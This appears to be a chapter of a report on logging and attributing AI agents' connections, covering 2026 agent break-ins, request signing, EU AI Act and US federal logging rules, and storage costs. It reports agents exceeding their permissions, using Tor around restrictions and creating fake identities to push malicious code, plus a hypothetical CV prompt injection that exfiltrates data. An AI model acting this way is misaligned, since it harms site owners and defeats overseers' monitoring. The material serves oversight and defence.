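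Investigators need records of refused requests to establish what an agent attempted. When the government announced the break-in, Marles said the agent's contact with three other government sites was entirely normal and that it had accessed only public information. But according to the later timeline, the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles may have been right about what the agent obtained there, but he was wrong to call the contact normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, some of it non-public.

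### The UK test

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for hacking exercises, to compare the ranges. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to get it approved, but a human maintainer rejected it.

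On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. AISI confirms that staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came up to three days after the first unsanctioned action.

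Even this discovery depended partly on luck. The agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Most of Tor's entry points are publicly listed, so a monitor can often recognise them from the addresses in a flow record. If the agent had connected to GitHub directly, its traffic would have been hard to distinguish from the software downloads AISI had meant to allow. AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that it had no monitoring for watching the evaluation as it ran.

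Someone outside AISI may have noticed first. Willison describes a diagram from AISI's technical report in which a person publicly warns that the proposed code contains malware, and the agent then argues back using two accounts. The agent could reply only while it was still running, so the warning came at most an hour after the alert and probably before it.

The network alert led staff to one agent. To find the rest of the 19 actions, they reviewed all 122 runs over the following hours and days, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis. They could review every run because there were so few. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and is checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

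### Where the time went

The delay between an agent's action and a warning to the affected organisation has four parts: event to record, record to detection, detection to understanding, and understanding to notification. The table breaks both cases into these parts using the published dates, which are in Australian time for the portal.

| Interval | Medicare portal | UK test |
|---|---|---|
| Event to record | Probably seconds in OpenAI's transcripts; unknown for the portal's logs | Probably seconds |
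| Record to detection | Up to 54 days | Up to about three days |
| Detection to understanding | Part of the next 29 days | Less than an hour for the malicious proposal, days for all the runs |
| Understanding to notification | The rest of those 29 days | At most a week from the alert, for GitHub |

OpenAI hasn't said when it understood the incident well enough to warn anyone, so the 29 days can't be divided further. The one-week limit for GitHub comes from AISI's statement that it notified the company before publishing. The law firm Lowenstein dates the publication to 4 August.

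Logging normally produces a record very soon after an event, if the right events are logged. The wait for detection accounts for up to two-thirds of the Australian delay, and logging shortens it only if a program or a person checks the records soon after they arrive. OpenAI presumably had the transcript of the break-in in June but didn't examine it until the review. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its test runs in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this monitoring allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours. The article doesn't specify whether the 48 hours began with the break-in or its discovery.

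Good records also help people understand an incident faster, especially if the operator shares them. Services Australia confirmed the flaw four days after seeing the email. OpenAI's email named an affected page and a report file, and offered supporting evidence on request. If a notice includes the exact times in UTC, the source addresses, the full requests and the names of any files created, the recipient can search its logs immediately. The recipient also needs to keep its logs long enough to cover a late notice.

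Some of the delay occurred on the receiving side and had little to do with logs. In September 2026, the email waited in the inbox for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) had reported that national auditors found Services Australia's arrangements for managing such incidents only partly effective.

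Better logging does little to shorten the last interval, in which a company that knows what happened decides whether and when to tell anyone, but a legal deadline could. The rapid review recommends that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. However, a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't make it look for incidents sooner. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August, Services Australia would have had its warning by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in.

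### Identifying an agent in inbound logs

OpenAI's email identified the intruder. Without such an email, a receiving organisation has to work out who was calling from its inbound logs. Lowenstein expects questions of authority, attribution and evidence to become more important in legal disputes about agents. Here is an invented entry from the web log of the supplier's file store, for the download of the price list:

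```
203.0.113.24 [14/Oct/2026:14:02:07 +0000] "GET /prices.xlsx" 200 4100000 "curl/8.7.1"
```

The supplier can look up the address in a public register and find the company that holds it, which is often a cloud provider with thousands of customers. Some AI companies publish the address ranges that their web crawlers use, and a match is good evidence that the request came from that company's systems. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that it came from elsewhere, because a company's research agent may connect from an address outside those ranges. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from a rented sandbox at Modal, and the agent in the UK test used Tor. The published ranges also change, so an investigator needs the version from the day of the request.

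The last field is the *user-agent string*, the name and version that the program gives for itself. It helps the supplier find agents that identify themselves honestly and group requests that probably came from the same software. However, an agent that controls an ordinary browser will usually send the browser's user-agent string.

An *access token*, a credential sent with a request, is stronger evidence of who sent the request than an address is, as long as the token's owner is the one using it. In May, OpenAI's agents wrote to Hugging Face with other people's tokens, so an audit log would have shown the names of the tokens' owners. The Medicare portal's reporting page didn't require a token. Requiring every visitor to log in would produce better records, but it would work against the purpose of publishing statistics, which is to let anyone read them.

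### Signed requests

A cryptographic signature can identify the operator without requiring an account. *HTTP Message Signatures*, a 2024 IETF standard, specifies how a program can sign chosen parts of a web request. *Web Bot Auth*, an IETF project begun in 2025, applies the standard to bots and agents. The operator publishes its public key on its website, where the receiving server can fetch it to check the signature on each request.

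If the retailer's agent signed its download, the request could include these two headers, shortened here:

```
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority");created=1791986527;expires=1791986827;keyid="poqk…";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0…:
```

`@authority` means the signature covers the name of the host, in this case the supplier's file store. The two numbers are times in seconds, and the signature is valid for the five minutes between them. `keyid` identifies the key, and `tag` marks the signature as made for Web Bot Auth. If the check succeeds, the supplier knows that someone with the retailer's private key signed a request to this host at about 14:02.

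This signature doesn't cover the path, so anyone who copied the request could attach the signature to a request for `payroll.xlsx` until the signature expired. Encryption makes copying difficult for outsiders, but an intermediary that decrypts the traffic could still copy the request. To prevent this reuse, the agent's software can also sign the method, the path and a hash of the body, and include a number that the server accepts only once.

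Web servers don't usually log these headers unless configured to. The supplier should record the key's identifier and the result of the check when the request arrives, because the retailer may have replaced the key by the time an investigator wants to repeat the check. To trace the request to a particular run, the retailer would need a separate key for each run or a record of which run sent each signature.

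Some companies, including OpenAI with its ChatGPT agent, began signing their agents' requests before the IETF had finished its work on Web Bot Auth. But a company can sign one product's requests without signing those of its research agents. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, and no published account mentions a signature.

An unsigned request may therefore come from a person's browser, an agent whose operator hasn't adopted signing, a script written by an agent that otherwise signs its requests, or an agent that deliberately avoids signing. If 100 of every 1,000 requests to a website come from agents and 30 of those are signed, agents still send 70 of the 970 unsigned requests. That is about 7%, compared with 10% of all requests, so the website's owner learns very little from a missing signature.

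An operator can reduce the ambiguity by having its outbound proxy sign every request, including those from scripts the model has written. The private key then stays out of the agent's reach. The proxy can sign only the traffic it decrypts. If OpenAI had signed its requests this way in June and the portal had logged the signatures, Services Australia could have known whom to call about a suspicious request, but only after noticing that it was suspicious.

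## The EU AI Act: what logs the law requires

Hugging Face, Services Australia and the other organisations that agents broke into in 2026 had to rely on whatever logs they or the companies running the agents had chosen to keep. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) requires some logs for *high-risk* AI systems, mainly those that are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or that perform a safety function in a regulated product. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke combines the two texts in a marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

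The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work.

### Making logs and keeping them

Article 12 concerns the system's design. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically for as long as it exists, and the records must help people to do the following:

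- notice when the system may present a risk, or when someone has substantially modified it
- monitor the system after it goes on sale, which is the provider's job
- monitor it in daily use, which is the deployer's job.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider decides which events to record, as long as the level of traceability suits the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 12* page had the same wording in April 2026, so the Omnibus changed when the duty starts without changing what it requires.

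Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. By comparison, providers must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years.

Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. If a provider runs the system on its own servers and gives deployers no copy of the logs, the deployers have almost nothing to keep. Article 13 reduces this problem a little by requiring the instructions to describe, "where relevant", how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. An authority can also demand access to the provider's logs if it gives its reasons.

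### When the duties start

The logging articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, according to the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex. The Annex III duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the dates were moved because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

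Systems already in use before the starting date have to comply only if their design changes significantly after it, or if they are meant for public authorities, in which case the deadline is 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring agent it deployed in November 2027 without the required logs. The exemption may not last long, because companies often replace an agent's model or give it new tools, and a regulator could consider that a significant change.

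### Which agents the duties cover

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how independently it works. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that certification bodies use to state which technologies they can assess.

Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore covered, but the retailer's price agent isn't. The provider of a system in one of these areas can still conclude that the system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. The provider has to document that assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it.

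A company can also become a provider without developing anything. Suppose the retailer buys a general-purpose agent for office work and later uses it to rank job applicants. This change of purpose makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system, so it has to make sure the agent can record the required events. The original developer normally has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified in advance that customers mustn't turn its agent into a high-risk system.

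Even if these rules had already applied, they would not have covered most of the agents in the 2026 incidents. The Act excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Even when a developer was testing a model it had already released, a hacking exercise isn't one of the uses listed in Annex III.

The developers of the most powerful models have separate duties to report incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The examples given are cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It's unclear whether a model's attack on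 somebody else's systems, such as Hugging Face's, would count. These reporting duties don't specify which connections developers should log.

### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the retailer pays a software company for an agent that screens job applicants, which the company runs on its own servers. The agent reads each CV, sends the text to another company's language model, checks the applicant's degree with an outside service, and looks at any work samples the applicant has posted online. It then gives the retailer a ranked list, which a recruiter uses to decide whom to interview. The software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

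| Record | Who holds it | How long the Act requires them to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log: CV received, tool calls, score, software version | Software company | At least six months |
| Any part of that log the retailer receives, such as the recruiter's changes to the ranking | Retailer | At least six months |
| Proxy log of the agent's connections | Software company | At least six months if the proxy is part of the product; otherwise unclear |
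| API audit log of degree checks | Degree-checking service | No period set in these articles |
| Technical documentation | Software company | Ten years after the product goes on the market |

The degree-checking service isn't a provider or deployer of the agent, so the software company has to secure access to the service's log by contract. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply tools and services for it, which must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The software company could use this agreement to require the service to keep its audit log for six months and include the agent's trace identifier in each entry. The requirement for a written agreement doesn't apply to suppliers of free, open-source tools.

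The retailer must tell applicants that it uses the agent. If it rejects an applicant in March 2028 and she learns in October that everyone from her university got a low score, the companies could have deleted the log entries in September, after keeping them for the minimum six months. An equality body investigating her complaint can ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator, to obtain records from the companies, but the authority can't obtain entries they have already deleted.

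Because the retention period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", the software company would have trouble defending six months for a hiring system if national law gives rejected applicants a year to sue. Six months can also be too short for anyone to discover a problem, as with Anthropic's January incident.

### Reporting a serious incident

Suppose one applicant has hidden instructions in a CV. The agent follows them, writes a script and uploads 400 other applicants' CVs to a file-sharing site. The retailer notices on 6 March 2028. If this is a *serious incident*, Article 26 requires the retailer to inform the software company immediately, and then the regulator.

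An event is a serious incident if the AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The leak could fall into the last category, because the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right.

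Under Article 73, the software company has to report the incident as soon as it establishes that the agent caused it, or probably did. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives these deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in most cases, so 21 March for the leaked CVs
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a *widespread infringement*, a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

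The company may send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before its investigation changes the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A company could break this rule if it rebuilt its servers before telling the authorities and hadn't copied the logs.

Good connection logs make it easier to meet the deadline. The software company would need to show that the agent, not a recruiter or an intruder with a stolen password, uploaded the CVs. It could match the proxy log to the run that processed the hostile CV and count the bytes sent.

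Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027, so probably no provider has to report under it yet.

### Does the Act require connection logs?

Article 12 requires a record of "events", which the Act doesn't define. Nothing in it mentions network connections, addresses or proxies.

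The Act's text gives some support for keeping only application logs, such as the agent's transcript. Its one detailed list of fields, for biometric systems, contains nothing about networks. The duties to keep logs also cover only logs that the AI system generates automatically. On a natural reading, that excludes the retailer's office firewall log, even if the agent's traffic passes through the firewall. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends an *inference log*, which records each time the model produces an output, and links it to all three purposes of Article 12. Its other suggestions, such as tracking datasets and experiments, don't involve network records either.

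This makes sense for a system that receives a CV and returns a score, but an agent's scripts can open connections that its application log doesn't show. In the case of the leaked CVs, the inference log would contain the hostile CV and the script but might not show the upload. It would then have failed to help identify a risk, which Article 12 requires logs to do.

Article 15 also supports keeping connection logs. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate them and, where appropriate, to have measures for detecting such attacks. A record of where an agent sends data is an obvious way to detect an attack that makes it send data to the wrong place.

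The strength of this argument depends on what the agent can do. If it can call only three fixed functions, and the harness logs the destination and result of every call, an application log would probably be enough. If it can run its own scripts or browse freely, the provider would probably need to record connections to fulfil the purposes of Article 12. Even then, the Act doesn't require the record to come from outside the agent or to be tamper-evident. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by making the proxy part of its product, because the system then generates the proxy's log.

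### Standards and guidance

Technical standards may settle some of this. A standard that the EU has officially recognised for a law is called a *harmonised standard*, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers.

The international standard for logging in AI systems is ISO/IEC 24970. According to the abstract on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page, it will set out common capabilities, requirements and an *information model*, a shared structure for describing events. Companies are meant to use it alongside a risk management process. National bodies finished voting on an earlier draft on 11 February 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* listed the European edition for publication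 on 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

Europe is also writing its own standard, prEN 18229-1, to fit the Act more closely. CEN's committee sent out a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in May. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and covers how to implement logging, how to choose events through risk management, and what to tell deployers. It distinguishes changes inside the AI system, such as in its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as in its users or environment. None of the topics VDE lists is specifically about connections, but a provider that honestly analyses an agent's risks would probably conclude that it should log some connections.

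The European Commission has to write guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, among others. It has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Its guidance on serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025, but it was still collecting comments on a draft until 7 November that year. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the draft's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications, downtime and unexpected behaviour. An agent contacting an unfamiliar site could count as unexpected behaviour, but it would be a serious incident only if it led to one of the harms listed in the Act.

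### Personal data in the logs

The applicant-screening agent handles names, addresses, employment histories and sometimes health information, so its logs probably contain personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to them alongside the AI Act. The GDPR requires companies to collect personal data for a stated purpose, to collect no more than they need for that purpose, and to delete or anonymise it when they no longer need it.

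Logs that leave out the payloads can still identify people. The address of the degree-checking service identifies a company, but a connection to `marialopez.example` identifies an applicant who has her own website. A web address can also contain a name or an application number. For inbound connections, the address of a recruiter's computer may reveal who was working and when.

The six-month minimum applies only if data protection law doesn't provide otherwise. The two laws don't conflict over logs that the AI Act clearly requires, because the GDPR allows companies to process personal data to comply with a legal obligation. Article 12 may not require connection logs, however, in which case the software company needs another justification for keeping them, such as security, and has to weigh it against the applicants' interests. The same applies if it wants to keep any log for longer than the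 AI Act requires.

The AI Act explicitly allows companies to process sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias, if they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The articles on logging contain no such permission, so a company that keeps full payloads because they might be useful one day would have a weak legal justification.

### What each safeguard gives up

A company can reduce the personal data in its logs in several ways, but most of them also remove evidence. The table uses invented entries to show how one CV from the upload might appear in the log under each method.

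| Method | What the log contains | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 09:14:22, POST to `share.example/upload`, Maria Lopez's complete CV | Nothing |
| Destination only | 09:14:22, 2.1 MB sent to `share.example` | Whether it was a CV, and whose |
| Masking | 09:14:22, POST to `share.example/upload`, "[NAME], born [DATE], nurse" | Which applicant to warn |
| Separate keys | 09:14:22, POST to `share.example/upload`, content encrypted with key 0417 | The content, if the key is gone |
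| Restricted access | The full entry, which only two named employees can open | Time, and the chance that someone else notices a problem |

A *destination-only log* is enough to raise an alarm about an unfamiliar site, but it is much less useful when an agent sends data to a service it is supposed to use, such as the model provider. The software company would know that the agent had sent the provider 2.1 megabytes, but not whether the data included the CV of someone who had withdrawn her application.

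*Masking* replaces names and other identifying details before the software writes the entry. Automatic masking misses some of them, for instance when the agent has compressed or encoded the data, and it can also remove details that matter. To let investigators match entries about one person, the company could replace each name with its hash, but anyone with the list of 400 applicants could hash every name in a fraction of a second and see which ones match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the people who read the log don't have the key.

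With *separate keys*, the software encrypts each applicant's payloads with a different key, and someone outside the technical team holds the keys. The company can later delete one applicant's data by destroying her key, even if copies of the log remain in backups. But nobody can search the encrypted text without first decrypting it. Hugging Face found most of the stolen secrets only after decoding its logs, and also needing 400 keys from another department would have made that harder.

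*Restricted access* preserves all the evidence, but the company still stores everything, so it doesn't satisfy the rules on collecting less data and deleting it on time. It works best combined with another method.

The company can also keep different parts of the log for different periods, for example payloads for 30 days and tool calls and destinations for a year. After 30 days, an investigator could still see where the agent had connected but not what it had sent. The payloads would probably have been gone in the case of OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal, which OpenAI documented up to 54 days afterward. The company would need to make sure that the payloads weren't part of the log it must keep for six months.

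### Enforcement

No authority can yet penalise a company for breaking Articles 12, 19 or 26, because they don't apply until December 2027. From then, national regulators will supervise most companies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. If OpenAI sold a hiring agent built on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise it. The software company in the example uses another company's model, so it would answer to a national regulator.

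The Omnibus gives the AI Office powers that could help with missing logs. The Office can order a company to retain all the data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, and fine the company for disobeying. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day that a company refuses to submit to an investigation or provide information the Office has ordered.

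An order to retain data can't bring back logs the company has already deleted. The AI Office can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement, but the minimum retention period is only six months. If the Office opened an investigation in the seventh month, the company might have lawfully deleted the log that would have shown what its agent did.

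## The US federal logging rule: how long to keep records and what it costs

The US government has required its agencies to keep logs for longer than the EU's six-month minimum. Its 2021 rule also listed the network records that the AI Act leaves out, including flow records, proxy logs, DNS queries and API activity. Most agencies never met that rule, and in May 2026 the White House replaced it with a less demanding one, largely because of the cost.

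Neither rule binds private companies or has special provisions for AI agents. If a federal agency or its contractor runs an agent on the agency's behalf, the rules treat the agent's connections like those of any other software on the network. National security systems are exempt. Government auditors closely monitored how the first rule was carried out, so there is an unusually detailed account of large organisations trying to keep connection logs for years.

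### What the 2021 memo required

In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing networks, and used it to break into the systems of several US agencies. The first update went out in March, and the intrusion was discovered in December. By then, an agency that kept its logs for six months had deleted those from March.

Young (2021), in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, cites SolarWinds as a reason for the new requirements. Shalanda Young was then acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues instructions to agencies. Her memo, known as M-21-31, sorts logs into four classes of *criticality*, from 0 for those most useful in detecting threats to 3 for the least useful. It then rates each agency by the classes it keeps,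 along with other measures:

| Tier | Logs the agency keeps | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Only some of class 0, or none | None |
| 1, basic | All of class 0 | August 2022 |
| 2, intermediate | Classes 0 to 2 | February 2023 |
| 3, advanced | All four classes | August 2023 |

Flow records, proxy logs, DNS queries and API activity are in class 0. Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in *active storage*, where staff can use them easily, and for 18 months in cheaper *cold storage*. They had to keep Google Cloud's logs in active storage for only six months, and full packet captures for only 72 hours.

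The memo also required each log entry to include, where applicable, the time to the millisecond, the source and destination addresses and a session number, and, where appropriate, the user and the command. Proxy logs had to include the source port, which was missing from the retailer's records when two scripts connected at almost the same moment. Agencies had to check their logs against stored hashes for as long as they kept the logs, and send an alert whenever logging stopped unexpectedly.

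### Three agencies out of 23

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 23 civilian agencies at the final deadline. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) lists three at tier 3, none at tier 2, three at tier 1 and 17 at tier 0. Two of the three agencies that met the deadline, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, credited their success to work they had begun before the memo.

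An agency stayed at tier 0 until every one of its systems met the tier 1 requirements, so the rating understated some agencies' progress. One official told GAO that his agency was at tier 0 with 98% of the work for tier 1 done.

Officials at 17 agencies cited funding or other resource constraints as obstacles to compliance, and 17 agencies needed more storage. Twelve had trouble with old or complicated technology, and eight were short of staff. One official estimated that compliance would take more than nine years without enough extra money for contractors.

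Another official said his agency would have to collect 70 terabytes of logs a day instead of 7. It would also have had to keep them for two and a half years instead of one, so its stored logs would have grown from about 2.6 petabytes to 64, a factor of 25.

Some agencies made progress after GAO's count. The US Agency for International Development, for example, said it had reached tier 2, according to FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards*. But in May 2026, GAO still listed all 19 of its recommendations on logging as open because the agencies hadn't provided enough evidence to close them. GAO's status notes don't give tiers, so they don't show whether an agency was nearly finished or had hardly started.

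### The 2026 replacement

On 22 May 2026, OMB director Russell Vought rescinded M-21-31 with immediate effect. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) credits the old memo with improving agencies' logging but concludes that some of its requirements were "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective" for most agencies. His example is keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use.

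The new memo, M-26-14, distinguishes *searchable* logs, which analysts can use immediately, from *retrievable* logs, which they must first prepare, for instance by moving them out of an archive.

| | M-21-31 (2021) | M-26-14 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for immediate use | 12 months for most logs | 6 months |
| Total period | 30 months for most logs | 12 months |
| Full packet capture | 72 hours | No period given |
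| What to log | A long list of log types and fields | Whatever answers a list of questions |
| Checking logs with hashes | Required from tier 1 | Required from Level 3 of 4 |

The questions in M-26-14 include which identity performed an operation, which addresses and ports a connection used, and how much data of what type an incident affected. An agency could determine the amount of data from flow records, but to determine the type, it would need at least a file name from a proxy or API audit log, and sometimes the payload.

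An agency could meet every deadline in the memo and still keep searchable logs for only half the required minimum of six months. The memo measures agencies on a new scale, on which Level 3 requires three months of searchable logs and Level 4 requires six, but its deadlines stop at Level 3.

Those deadlines count from the day the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to designing log systems. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) gives the publication date as 20 August 2026, which puts the Level 3 deadline at 6 July 2027.

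PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires 12 months of audit logs, with the latest three months immediately available for analysis. Level 3 of the federal scale uses the same periods.

CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* quotes an executive at Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, welcoming the flexibility of the change. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that OMB had cancelled the old rule before the new guidance existed. He expected that for six months or more, agencies would have little reason to budget for logging. The dates support his prediction, since CISA took the full 90 days it had for the guidance and agencies then had another 90 to write their plans.

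The change may also save less than it appears to. According to PUPUWEB's *US National Archives Records Administration updates record retention rules*, a schedule from the National Archives requires agencies to keep event logs for 30 months and packet captures for at least 72 hours, the same periods as in M-21-31. Vought leaves such schedules in force. Unless the Archives has changed this one, agencies can't delete event logs any sooner and can save money only by moving them to cheaper storage earlier.

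### A thousand agents for a year

Suppose an operator has 1,000 agents that each make 2,000 requests a day, for a total of 2 million requests a day. Suppose also that a flow record takes up 150 bytes, a proxy entry 1 kilobyte, and the full payload of a request and its reply 50 kilobytes. The 150 bytes are enough for both directions of traffic and a few added details such as the container's name. The 1 kilobyte is realistic, since an official told GAO that his agency collected over 13 billion log entries a day, almost 15 terabytes, which is a little over 1 kilobyte each.

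| Record | Per day | Per year | Stored after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow records | 0.3 GB | 0.11 TB | 0.27 TB |
| Proxy entries | 2 GB | 0.73 TB | 1.8 TB |
| Full payloads | 100 GB | 36.5 TB | 91 TB |

Thirty months of flow records would fit on a laptop, but the payloads for the same period would need a few hundred times as much space. This helps explain why M-21-31 required only 72 hours of packet capture, which for these payloads takes up 0.3 terabytes.

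The price depends on what the operator does with the records. A cloud log service may charge for *ingestion* (receiving the data and indexing it for searches) and for each month of storage. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* distinguishes the period when records can be queried interactively from the period when the service keeps them at lower cost. Retrieving records from an archive may cost extra.

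Prices vary with the provider, region and contract, so the following calculation uses assumed round numbers rather than any company's price list: $1 to ingest a gigabyte, $0.10 a month to keep it searchable, $0.01 a month to archive it, and $0.05 to retrieve it. Anyone with a real quote can substitute its figures:

```
cost per GB = ingestion + (searchable months × rate) + (archive months × rate)

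2026 minimum:  $1 +  6 × $0.10 +  6 × $0.01 = $1.66
2021 minimum:  $1 + 12 × $0.10 + 18 × $0.01 = $2.38
```

Under the 2026 minimum, one year's records from the 1,000 agents would cost the following, rounded to the dollar. The last column is the price of retrieving the whole archive (half a year's records) once.

| Record | Ingestion | Searchable storage | Archive | Total | One full retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
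| Flow records | $110 | $66 | $7 | $182 | $3 |
| Proxy entries | $730 | $438 | $44 | $1,212 | $18 |
| Full payloads | $36,500 | $21,900 | $2,190 | $60,590 | $913 |

The proxy log costs about $1.20 per agent per year, and would cost about $6 if every price were five times higher. Keeping it for the 30 months set by the 2021 memo would raise the total to $1,737, about 3% of the cost of keeping payloads for 12 months. An operator with a limited budget therefore saves much more by choosing which payloads to keep than by deleting its proxy log early.

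Cutting retention from 30 months to 12, a 60% reduction, lowers the cost by only 30% because the operator pays for ingestion either way. The percentage saved would be larger if ingestion were cheaper.

These totals exclude staffing, which may cost more than the storage. One official told GAO that his agency would need to triple the size of the team responsible for its logs.

The agencies' trouble with M-21-31 is weak evidence that logging agents' connections is too expensive. At the assumed rates, the agency facing 70 terabytes a day would pay about $26 million a year for ingestion alone, but that data comes from an entire department's computers and services. If the agency also ran the 1,000 agents, their proxy entries would add 2 gigabytes a day to the 7 terabytes it already collected, or 0.03%.

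Ingestion is the largest cost in every row of the table, and an operator can avoid some of it. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA warns against sending everything to one analytics platform, which becomes costly and brittle as the volume grows. CISA prefers a collection method suited to each source. The operator could write its payloads directly to an archive and index only the proxy log. At $0.01 a month, and with no charge for writing, a year's payloads would then cost $4,380 to keep for 12 months instead of $60,590. Analysts would use the proxy log to find the right hour, then retrieve that hour's payloads.

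### Why logged model calls grow so fast

An average of 50 kilobytes may be much too low for an agent's calls to its model, because the harness usually resends the whole conversation at every step.

Suppose a conversation has 200 turns and each turn adds 4 kilobytes. The first request contains 4 kilobytes, the second 8 and the last 800. For *n* turns that each add *a* kilobytes, the total is:

```
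a × n × (n + 1) / 2  =  4 × 200 × 201 / 2  =  80,400 kB, or about 80 MB
```

The new text totals 200 × 4 = 800 kilobytes, or 0.8 megabytes, so the log is about 100 times larger than the conversation it records. Doubling the conversation to 400 turns would double the new text but roughly quadruple the log, to 321 megabytes.

The average request in the 200-turn conversation is 402 kilobytes. If half of the 2 million daily requests averaged that size, they would produce 402 gigabytes a day, four times the amount assumed for all payloads.

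To avoid this, the operator can store each message once, under its hash, and record each request as a list of hashes. With 32-byte hashes, the lists for all 200 requests take about 0.64 megabytes, so the complete record is about 1.4 megabytes instead of 80. An investigator can still rebuild every request exactly.

The lists of hashes are worth the extra space because some harnesses shorten or rewrite earlier messages when a conversation gets long. A changed message has a new hash, so the change is visible in the list. If the log contained only each turn's additions, an investigator would assume that the model was still receiving the original text.

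This method is called *deduplication*. Its main weakness is that many requests depend on one stored copy. If the copy of the employee's first instruction is lost or damaged, that instruction is missing from all 200 requests, so the operator should keep backups.

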